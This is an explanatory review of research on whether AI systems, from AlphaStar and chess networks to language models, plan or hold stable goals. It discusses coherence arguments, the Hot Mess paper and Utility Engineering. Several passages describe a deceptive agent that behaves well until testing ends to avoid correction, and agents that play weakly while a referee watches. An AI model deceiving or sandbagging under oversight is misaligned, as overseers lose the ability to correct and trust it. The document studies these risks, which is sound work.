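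To find positions that simple heuristics would not solve, the study started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In a typical example, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. White's first move seems only to lose a knight unless the player sees the checkmate that follows. The question was whether the network represents White's second move when it chooses the first.

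The researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. If the network's choice changed, it depended on something in that square's activity. In one of the later layers, replacing the activity for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the correct first move's probability from, for instance, 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

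They also found a connection that carries information from that future square to the square of the immediate move. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%, or by an equivalent amount. A simple probe could also read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so its accuracy depended mostly on what the network had learned in training.

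Jenner and colleagues point out that they tested only difficult puzzles and only one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. This network, like AlphaGo Zero's, learned from a search, so it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network about what training on rewards alone can produce.

### When look-ahead loses to habit

The same chess network can also plan and then not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if its computation had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move.

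The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the connection that carries the future move made the correct move less likely, as before. But the correct moves were mostly aggressive, and 87% of the puzzles involved giving up material. In about two thirds of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. Its estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move in 97% of cases. As with the CoinRun agent, the part that chose moves and the part that estimated their value disagreed.

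The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had failed, but it failed 129 that the original had solved.

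Training would have rewarded the network for solving these puzzles if the positions had come up. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search that produces the training examples on the same puzzles. On average, it put 93% of its visits on the correct move. A preference for safety probably served the network well in ordinary games, and it carried over to rare positions where it was wrong.

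### Rhymes, sums and Othello

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported modest planning in a language model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its network represented a possible final word for the second line before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed that word inside the network, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. A model can learn this by predicting text, because poets choose earlier words to suit a later rhyme. But Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations like Anthropic's hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

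Other researchers have looked for a general method inside a network and found many partial rules. People usually add large numbers with one procedure, working from right to left and carrying. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found a "bag of heuristics" in language models instead. Individual neurons respond to narrow features of a sum, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits, and raise the probability of answers that fit. For 47 + 35, one neuron might favor numbers in the 80s and another numbers that end in 2. Together they favor 82 without any step that carries a one.

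The evidence from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces, is mixed. Jenner and colleagues mention that networks trained only to continue written lists of moves learned to keep track of the board, which nobody had shown them. But a 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, reported that such a network worked out the board with many separate rules, each for a few squares in a particular arrangement, rather than a general rule for flipping pieces.

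Neither task needs planning, since a sum has one right answer and the Othello networks were not rewarded for winning. These results therefore don't contradict the Sokoban studies, but they do show that correct answers, and even an accurate internal picture of the board, can come from a large collection of narrow rules. Hubinger and colleagues' formula may explain the difference, since Sokoban levels vary much more than sums of short numbers.

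### What this means for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The chess results show that a single trained network can both plan and rely on heuristics, and which one determines its behavior may depend on the situation. The same could be true of AlphaStar, so its rebuilt factory doesn't rule out planning elsewhere in the game.

A treacherous turn requires a goal that extends beyond the current task, which is much more than a plan for completing that task. The Sokoban network's plan consists of directions for squares on one board, and the network deletes each move once the agent has made it. The chess network's look-ahead covers the next few moves, and the language model's planned rhyme matters only until the end of the line. None of these studies found a representation of anything the network was trying to bring about after the current task.

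The closest work on OpenAI Five itself is still by Raiman and colleagues, who used probes but no interventions. Bush and colleagues described their results as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that it had learned to plan. If they were right, nobody had shown this for OpenAI Five or AlphaStar before 2025.

Similar experiments on those systems would be harder. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is public and has 1.29 million parameters, about 120 times fewer than OpenAI Five. Researchers could also guess that a Sokoban plan would give a direction for each square, but a plan in Dota 2 has no equally obvious form. OpenAI Five's memory was not laid out like a map, and in Sokoban, the recurrent network without such a layout did worse and gained nothing from extra time. So the Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce a planner, but they are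 weak evidence that it did so in Dota 2 or StarCraft. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

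## What could these systems show about whether future AI would have stable long-term goals?

The plan that the network makes to solve a Sokoban level is useful only until the boxes are in place, but Bostrom's scenario requires a goal that lasts far longer. People who cited AlphaGo or AlphaStar as evidence for or against that scenario first had to decide, mostly from watching games, whether a machine had any goal of its own.

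### Can behavior reveal a goal?

Some writers on AI risk thought theory had already largely answered this question. Their argument, known as a coherence argument, starts with an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose it would pay a dollar to swap a trip to Paris for one to Rome, another to swap Rome for Athens, and another to swap Athens for Paris. A travel agent could take three dollars and leave it with the trip it started with. An agent avoids such losses if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. They reasoned that a very intelligent AI would presumably stop wasting money, so it should end up looking like a maximizer of expected utility, even if the systems of 2019 were clumsy.

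Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), replied that this conclusion says almost nothing about how the AI would act. Take any policy at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gets 1 at every step and no other policy gets more, so it maximizes U perfectly. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It looks aimless, but it perfectly maximizes the utility function that gives 1 for each of its twitches. Similarly, when AlphaStar destroyed its own factory and began to rebuild it, it perfectly maximized some utility function that gives the highest score to exactly that sequence.

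The formula needs a small correction for games that can end. A policy that resigns at step 10 collects 10 points. Playing on would lose the point for that step but could collect one at each of the next 90, so resigning may not maximize the total. The formula works if it gives points only while every action so far has matched the policy. Shah accepted this correction.

People can also read a goal into a very simple program. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a forum essay, describes a robot that finds things that look blue and shoots them with a laser. Anyone who says the robot is trying to minimize blue soon has to add exceptions, such as one for holograms, to make the goal fit. The essay argues that the robot isn't minimizing anything and only does what its program says. "OpenAI Five is trying to win" is a better description than "the robot is trying to minimize blue" because it predicts much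 of the system's play in a few words. But it predicts play inside a match, and the dispute was about what such a system would do elsewhere.

Shah argued only against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He did not conclude that advanced AI would be harmless, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems anyway. Some defenders of the coherence arguments answer that training would never produce an agent that values particular twitches. They say reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it removes behavior like going around in circles, which wastes time and resources. This is a good reason to expect AlphaStar to waste less as it improves. But the argument assumes that training rewards outcomes and that the agent comes to care about them, and neither assumption comes from the mathematics.

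Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks the important question is which behaviors are probable. In her view, his construction shows only that coherence never lowers the probability of a behavior to zero. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent, using the example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but the quarreling couple will probably reach an agreement and drive off.

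In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. There is a utility function for which these choices are ideal. But if the assistant prefers its user to have a better membership and more money, both it and the people who made it have a reason to change how it chooses.

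Grace suggests that pressure toward coherence could come from the agent correcting itself, from designers or a selection process correcting it, or from competition with more coherent agents. She expects a corrected agent to resemble the original with less waste. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen will probably settle on twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. Since it stops undoing its own work, it pushes more steadily in one direction, which is roughly what people mean by goal-directed. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, likewise treats coherence as a pressure and not a necessity. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not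 apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

A more technical objection is that no theorem shows that agents must be coherent. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they obey four axioms. It does not establish that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything. Stories like the one about the three trips are meant to show that it will, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves.

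One of the axioms requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can't rank a piano against a boat, and still can't when ten dollars is added to the piano. The agent isn't indifferent, because then it would prefer the piano and ten dollars to the boat. If it starts with the piano and ten dollars, it could swap them for the boat and then swap the boat for the piano alone, ending up ten dollars worse off. But it can follow a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The rule forbids the second swap, and refusing that swap doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it doesn't prefer the piano to the boat. The agent avoids the loss even though no utility function describes its preferences.

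So an advanced AI need not have a single scale of value, though the objection doesn't settle which kind of agent training would tend to produce. I don't think the game-playing systems help much with that question, but they do illustrate Grace's uncertainty about strength.

None of these systems could examine and revise itself, but training selected the game-playing ones for better play, and AlphaStar's league added competition. This selection removed waste only where it lost games. AlphaStar was already a very strong player when it rebuilt its factory, so a good deal of incoherence can survive strong selection.

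### Six traits of agency

If no formula identifies a goal-directed system, another approach is to ask which abilities such a system has. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, did this in 2020 because he found the existing definitions inadequate. Any behavior fits some utility function. Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, works only if the observer already knows which goals are likely. For example, Yudkowsky's advice to assume that a chess program's move leads to a win works because everyone knows what chess programs are for. Ngo thought the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, a search guided by an objective explicitly represented inside the system, was a promising start. But he doubted that "explicitly represented" had a clear meaning, even for a human brain.

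He proposed six traits, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world. A model trained on abstract data might know a great deal and leave itself out of the picture.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only partly, since they also follow rules.
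- Scale: effects far away or far in the future influence its choices.
- Coherence: all of it works toward the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change and does not just repeat a pattern.

Ngo did not claim that the list was complete. He thought a calculator probably has none of the traits, and a car's navigation system is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic. He did not rate the four systems below on each trait, so the ratings here apply his definitions to their designs and to what people later learned about them.

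| Trait | AlphaGo | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None: it represented the board, not the program playing on it | Very low: each copy had an input for which hero it controlled, and nobody found more | Very low: it told its own units from the enemy's, and nobody found more | None seen: it learned from other people's writing, in which its own output played no part |
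| Planning | High: a hand-written search compared continuations | Unclear: probes predicted attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead, which may have been forecasting | Unclear: its openings came largely from people, and it sometimes undid its own work | Low: it chose one piece of text at a time and lost track of its own stories |
| Consequentialism | High: it compared moves by their estimated results | Medium: training reinforced actions that paid off later, but the network may not have weighed results itself | Medium: training rewarded winning but also penalized departures from human play | None: training never favored a prediction for its effects |
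| Scale | Low: one board and one game | Low: one match, with rewards fading over minutes | Low: one game, though the result counted fully from the start | Very low: one passage of at most 1,024 pieces of text |
| Coherence | High: one search chose almost every move | Medium: five copies shared their rewards, but scripts made some decisions | Low to medium: it destroyed a factory and rebuilt it | Very low: its outlook changed with the prompt |
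| Flexibility | Medium: it searched again after every move but overlooked an unlikely reply | Medium: it coped with thousands of new opponents, but one team beat it ten times | Low to medium: it scouted, but against Serral it kept building the same units until it lost | Low: it followed any prompt but had no plan to adapt |

The dispute was mostly about planning and flexibility, where the systems differ and the evidence is hard to interpret. A treacherous turn depends at least as much on self-awareness and scale, and all four systems rate near the bottom on both. Winning more games would not have changed those ratings, because Go and Dota 2 don't require either trait beyond the game itself.

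AlphaGo has the highest ratings for planning, consequentialism and coherence, and all three ratings are due to its search algorithm, which people wrote. A system can also have these traits without posing a threat. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans.

He thought that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five probably had "competence without comprehension", with no understanding of their objectives, but nobody had tested this by changing anything inside either network. AlphaStar raised its supply depots after the enemy had already run through, which fits his view. Its checks for a lair fit less well because they gathered information it could use later, though a learned habit would explain those too.

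A powerful system would not be safe just because it lacked understanding. Ngo's example is a program that trades very well on the stock market without understanding how its trading affects society. Such a program could gain a lot of power without aiming for it. But it could not plan to wait until it was strong enough to act against people, which is the danger Bostrom described.

### What the games left out

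*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that a chess program trying to win in the ordinary sense would object to an opponent's illegal moves, set traps for weaker players, and look for more games to win. Chess programs do none of this, and the post argues that larger networks and longer training would not produce these behaviors, because training never rewarded them. The post also claims that the program does not represent the boards it receives as part of the same game. That is too strong for AlphaGo, which carried part of its search from one move to the next, but AlphaGo did not look for more games either.

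Each game ended, and its result had no effect on the next. An agent that wants to win the current game and one that wants to win as many games as possible over its lifetime should therefore play the same moves, since the way to win the most games is to play each one as well as possible. Training would reward both agents equally, so it would not select for or against the longer-term goal, and nobody watching a match could tell which agent was playing.

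Designers could separate the two by linking the games. Suppose an agent has a surprise opening with a 90% chance of winning the first time it is used, after which opponents prepare for it. Its ordinary opening wins 60% of the time. The first game is worth 1 point and the second 10.

| What the agent does | First game | Second game | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the surprise at once | 0.9 × 1 | 0.6 × 10 | 6.9 |
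| Saves the surprise | 0.6 × 1 | 0.9 × 10 | 9.6 |

An agent that cares only about the current game would use a surprise opening immediately. Training that rewarded the total score across several games would favor an agent that saves the opening for when more is at stake. But that agent might only have learned a habit, such as "never use this opening when little is at stake", so the designers would have to vary the stakes and the number of games to see whether it adjusted sensibly.

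These systems began each game with a blank memory, so they had no record of earlier games to respond to. Only the network's parameters carried over. A goal can persist in the parameters, as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right did, but only as a fixed tendency that is the same in every game. The agent could not remember that it had held something back last time. Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive agent has to know which episode it is in before it can switch corners, so without memory it would need a clue on the screen.

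An agent's parameters did not change during a match, so a match could not test whether its goals would stay the same with further learning. That is a large part of what "stable" means when people worry about an AI that keeps learning after its release. Researchers could have partly tested this during training by saving copies of the agent at intervals and giving each copy the same choice between two possible goals. Fixed parameters also removed a motive for deception, since nothing an agent did in a match could lead to its correction.

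The designers also supplied AlphaGo's goal, so the match could not show what the program would have aimed at otherwise. In the systems without search, the network might have learned some other aim, but nearly every plausible substitute would have led to similar play in ordinary games. Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed such a substitute. A comparable test for AlphaStar would have required maps where winning no longer went with its usual correlates, such as having the larger army.

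Finally, the people who could alter these systems were not part of the game. A system can deceive an overseer only if it can observe something about the overseer and influence what the overseer does. Board games allow neither, and Yudkowsky doubted that AlphaGo was hiding its strength on purpose. Designers could have added an overseer to Dota 2, such as a referee who watches the first ten minutes of a match and bans any tactic that looks too strong for the rest of it. Agents trained in that game might learn to play weakly until the referee stopped watching. If they also held back when the referee watched at unusual times, and not otherwise, they would be responding to oversight rather than to the time, though still only to win one match.

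In reply to the forum post, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, interpreted chess programs differently. The institute's essay *The Problem* cites chess partly to answer people who say that AI will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. A chess game has many turns, and the program seems to pursue a single goal throughout. On this view, chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could check them all, not because they lack goals. The post's author answered that "trying to win" describes a program only among legal chess moves, and that a goal in the relevant sense should still describe the program outside those moves.

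They agree on what chess programs do, so their disagreement is partly about a word. The remaining question is whether a system that pursued one end so relentlessly in a narrow domain would do the same in a broader one. The staff member's answer assumes that future AI will have a broader domain, and uses the chess program only to show that such persistence is possible.

### Could small goals grow into large ones?

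Ngo thought that an AI trained on small tasks might develop large, long-term ambitions without anyone intending it, because something similar happened to humans. Evolution never selected people for caring about what would happen several centuries later or on the other side of the world. Yet some people devote their lives to science, politics or business in the hope of changing the whole world, and some hope their influence will last for millennia.

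His explanation is that an agent's goals use the concepts it has, so a goal extends to new situations when its concepts do. An agent that has always earned reward for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible. In the real world, it could apply the same aim to things that resemble the simulated resources. Similarly, agents that have always competed in a small arena might keep trying to outdo one another on a much larger scale.

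This mechanism needs concepts that apply outside the training task. AlphaGo's concepts were about positions on a Go board, and "winning" has no obvious counterpart elsewhere. A commenter on the chess post adds that AlphaGo's network, with an estimated 8.2 million parameters, may have been too small for a complex model of the world. OpenAI Five had concepts of gold and towers, but only as they exist in Dota 2. A language model is trained on text about money, companies, governments and the people who train AI systems, so a goal it acquired in a simple task could apply to much more. GPT-2 had some of these concepts but no apparent goal, while the game-playing agents had something closer to a goal but very few concepts.

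In an exchange with readers, Ngo gave a good argument that goals often stay limited in scope. Someone had raised the standard worry that an AI with the goal of settling a famous mathematical conjecture might turn the solar system into computers. Ngo replied that this story skips how the AI acquires its goal. If people reward an AI for solving problems, and during training it can only think about them, it might learn to solve problems by any means, or only by thinking. He compared this with ordering a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that one arrives, but people don't usually consider it, because the goal comes with a lot of context about reasonable ways to pursue it. He was unsure which kind of goal training would produce.

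He also argued that an intelligent system would develop the abilities in his list only if training selected for them. The human visual system does very sophisticated work without being goal-directed, and he could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer while having none of the six abilities. Evolution selected our ancestors for acting in the world, so people find it hard to separate understanding the world from wanting to change it, but the two might be easier to separate in a machine.

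The two arguments are compatible if one is about abilities and the other is about the scale of goals. Planning and self-awareness take resources to build, so training has to favor them. Increasing the scale of a goal may then take few additional resources, because an agent that can already plan across a task can plan across a longer one in the same way. The post about chess programs disputes this, arguing that any part of a network used to model the world outside the game could be used to evaluate chess moves instead, so training should eliminate that modeling. That seems right for a chess program of limited size, but the argument has less force for a network that needs to know about the outside world for its job.

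The human comparison has weaknesses too. Evolution selected for a strong drive for power in people, so human ambition may owe less to reasoning about distant goals than it seems. Ngo notes that people took over the planet without a plan spanning centuries, through many individuals each trying to extend their influence a little. Humans are also a single example of a species whose goals grew, chosen because humans are the ones making the comparison.

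Ngo expected interaction with a complex, competitive environment to favor agents that strategize over long periods. He also thought companies would deliberately train AI for long tasks, such as running a business, because it would be useful. He did not think a system's basic design would reveal much about its thinking, and predicted that an advanced AI trained without a model of its environment would still learn to plan with an implicit one. The Sokoban experiments later showed that this can happen, at least on a small scale.

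In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described the AI systems of the time as "quite unlike minds" and proposed understanding them by how people develop them, what tasks they perform and what they make possible. On this view, AlphaGo and the other systems were products that each did one job, and much more capable AI could consist of many such services without being a single agent with its own goals.

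### How much should one failure count?

People on both sides often treated a single game as strong evidence. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives a sense of how far it should have moved them. Start with even odds between two hypotheses, that AlphaStar is a bundle of heuristics and that it is a planner. Suppose that the chance of seeing at least one strange failure in its published games is 0.9 if it is a bundle and 0.8 if it is a planner, since imperfect planners fail strangely too. These numbers are only illustrative. After someone finds such a failure,

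P(bundle | failure) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The failure was likely on either hypothesis, with a probability of 0.9 on the bundle hypothesis and 0.8 on the other. The ratio is only 1.125, so finding the failure raises the probability of a bundle from 50% to 53%.

Someone who began with a firm opinion would keep it. The last column assumes ten independent failures, which is generous because many of AlphaStar's failures probably had the same cause.

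| Probability of a bundle at the start | After one failure | After ten independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 27% |
| 50% | 53% | 76% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% |

A critic could object that 0.8 is much too high, because a real planner would hardly ever destroy its own factory. If the chance were 0.2, one failure would raise the probability of a bundle from 50% to 82%. So part of the disagreement over AlphaStar was about how planners fail. AlphaGo and KataGo both had built-in search and still made senseless-looking mistakes, which supports a fairly high number, though neither program did anything quite like rebuilding the factory.

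The number also depends on how people found the failure. Suppose a planner makes a bizarre mistake in 1% of its games and a bundle does so in 2%. In 300 games, the chance of finding at least one such mistake is about 95% for the planner and 99.8% for the bundle, so finding one barely helps tell them apart. Counting all the mistakes would be more useful, since the planner should make about three and the bundle about six. Viewers who searched AlphaStar's replays mostly shared the most striking mistakes and did not count how often they happened.

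Good experiments produce results that are much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Bush and colleagues changed the plan they had decoded from the Sokoban network, and the agent took the new route. If a planner would do that 80% of the time and a bundle of heuristics 10% of the time, a single success would raise the probability that the agent is a planner from 50% to 89%.

Victories are weak evidence for the same reason failures are. OpenAI Five was likely to beat OG whether it was a well-trained planner or a very large, well-tuned bundle of heuristics. Believers in planning could therefore reasonably cite that win, and skeptics could reasonably cite the games it lost in the Arena. The two sides were also often answering different questions. The win was strong evidence that trial and error could master a 45-minute game, but it showed almost nothing about whether OpenAI Five would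 pursue anything after the match, because the match gave it no opportunity to do so.

Inferring something about future AI adds another uncertain step. Suppose a person thinks that advanced AI has a 50% chance of being a coherent agent if AlphaStar was a planner and a 40% chance if it was a bundle. With even odds on AlphaStar, the overall chance is 45%. After the failure, it is

0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.4 ≈ 0.447

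or 44.7%. Even proof that AlphaStar was nothing but a bundle would lower it only to 40%, because on these numbers the person never thought that AlphaStar had much bearing on what later systems would be like.

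## Do AI systems act more coherently as they become more capable?

AlphaGo, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and GPT-2 differed too much in design and purpose for anyone to compare them and tell whether the more capable ones were also more coherent. Language models made that comparison possible because companies release them in a range of sizes, and small and large models can attempt the same tasks. Developers have also trained these text predictors to work as agents, so the answer now matters for systems that people use.

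Some studies of coherence measure whether a model's answers are consistent, and others measure whether it stays on a task. A treacherous turn also requires a goal that lasts after the task ends, and there is much less evidence about whether models have such goals.

### A survey about intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four volunteers listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters sorted the list by intelligence and six sorted it by coherence. He asked the coherence raters to judge how well a single fixed utility function could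 explain each entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermined itself.

Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, and he asked each of them about either intelligence or coherence, not both. Raters ranked living creatures, organizations and AI models, and within each group the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. Raters also considered the AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

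These results are the opinions of a small group of people with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein called the work a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may see a clever creature as incoherent because they don't understand what it is doing, so crows could be as coherent as sea anemones but have purposes that are harder to guess.

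Even if the raters were right, a less coherent entity could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein estimated effectiveness as roughly an entity's capability multiplied by the fraction of it applied coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effectiveness of 8, while a system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% coherently would have an effectiveness of 30.

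He thought incoherence would at least be easier to notice, because an incoherent AI's problems would be obvious at every stage, while an AI that coherently pursued the wrong goal could make a treacherous turn. He added that if intelligence and coherence ever began to rise together, people should treat it as a warning sign.

### Consistent errors and random errors

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others at Anthropic and its fellows program measured models' errors instead of relying on opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance.

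Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program, and four automatic tests check the result. If the agent passes a test in a fraction p of its attempts, then for that test

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p)

The last two add up to the first. Averaging over the tests gives the totals for the task. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the agent always fails in the same way and close to 1 if nearly all its errors are random. Here are three imaginary agents that each make 20 attempts.

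| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the fourth test and passes the others | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| B: fails each test in 5 of the 20 attempts | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| C: fails each test in 1 of the 20 attempts | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

A and B fail equally often, but A has one persistent fault and B is erratic. C is much more reliable than B and has about a quarter of B's variance, yet its error-incoherence is higher. If an agent makes random mistakes and has the same pass rate on every test, its error-incoherence equals that pass rate, so it scores as more incoherent as it improves.

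Hägele and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

Their most robust finding was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length had much more random errors than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. Its answers, at least, did not look like those of a system with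 a settled aim of staying switched on.

On easy general-knowledge questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models'. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were more random or about equally random, and the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their average endpoint approached the lowest point faster than the spread of their endpoints shrank. That is, the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The setup deliberately imitated a mesa-optimizer, but a simple one whose goal was fully specified by the training data.

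Averaging several answers to a question reduced the random part of the error, as the mathematics predicts. An agent acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again. From these results, Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They added that a capable system might still consistently pursue a badly chosen training objective.

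### Did the paper overstate its case?

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to both the measure and the conclusion. He described a hypothetical model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It would be extremely "incoherent" under this definition but almost never wrong, and he saw no reason to conclude that it would not coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. Agent C in the table has the same property in a milder form. Under the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

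He also argued that the paper had emphasized the results on model size selectively, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He thought the results from small networks were even weaker evidence, because those networks made errors from lack of ability, whereas the worry about advanced AI is about what it would be inclined to do.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Another researcher, in the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, apologized for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. The researcher pointed out that greater intelligence went with more incoherence in two of the three main comparisons. But those two were the 2023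 survey and the small networks. The comparison that used real language models had mixed results, so RobertM seems right about model size.

The defender was more persuasive about what the paper tried to measure. AI companies try to reduce the total number of errors, but the paper is about what kind of errors remain. If a powerful model's remaining errors are mostly random, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. Another commenter connected this to the agent in CoinRun that ran past the coin. A system that becomes skilled before it acquires the right goal should fail consistently, as that agent did, so random failures are slight evidence against this danger. The commenter called the paper "extremely weak evidence" on the question but was glad that someone had found a way to study it.

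RobertM's best objection concerns deception. The defender said that a deceptive AI fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, which counts as bias. But it would do so only after testing. Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive agent on the grid, for example, would show no bias in the first two episodes, when it goes to corner A to avoid correction. If it sometimes made mistakes on the way to A, its error-incoherence would be close to 100%. So we can't tell from a high score whether an AI is only making honest mistakes or is also waiting for testing to end.

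Other critics questioned the finding about long reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the extra randomness would come from the questions and would be little evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. One commenter thought the finding was trivial, since harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes. But those mistakes didn't have to be random. A model could have given the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, and the measure would have counted this as bias.

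A commenter also pointed out that varied behavior isn't always incoherent. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, and variety is desirable in creative writing. The researchers avoided this problem by using tasks with a correct answer or a definite target, but their results therefore provide little evidence about open-ended goals.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

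A year earlier, a study from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, had suggested the opposite. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated the questions with the options in both orders.

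To summarize the answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers so that the probability of choosing x over y was

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. If the formula predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, a single scale of value describes the model's answers well.

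Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences like the traveler's among Paris, Rome and Athens. Three choices made by coin toss would form a circle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models circles occurred less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

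Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues found in language models were disturbing. From GPT-4o's choices, they calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

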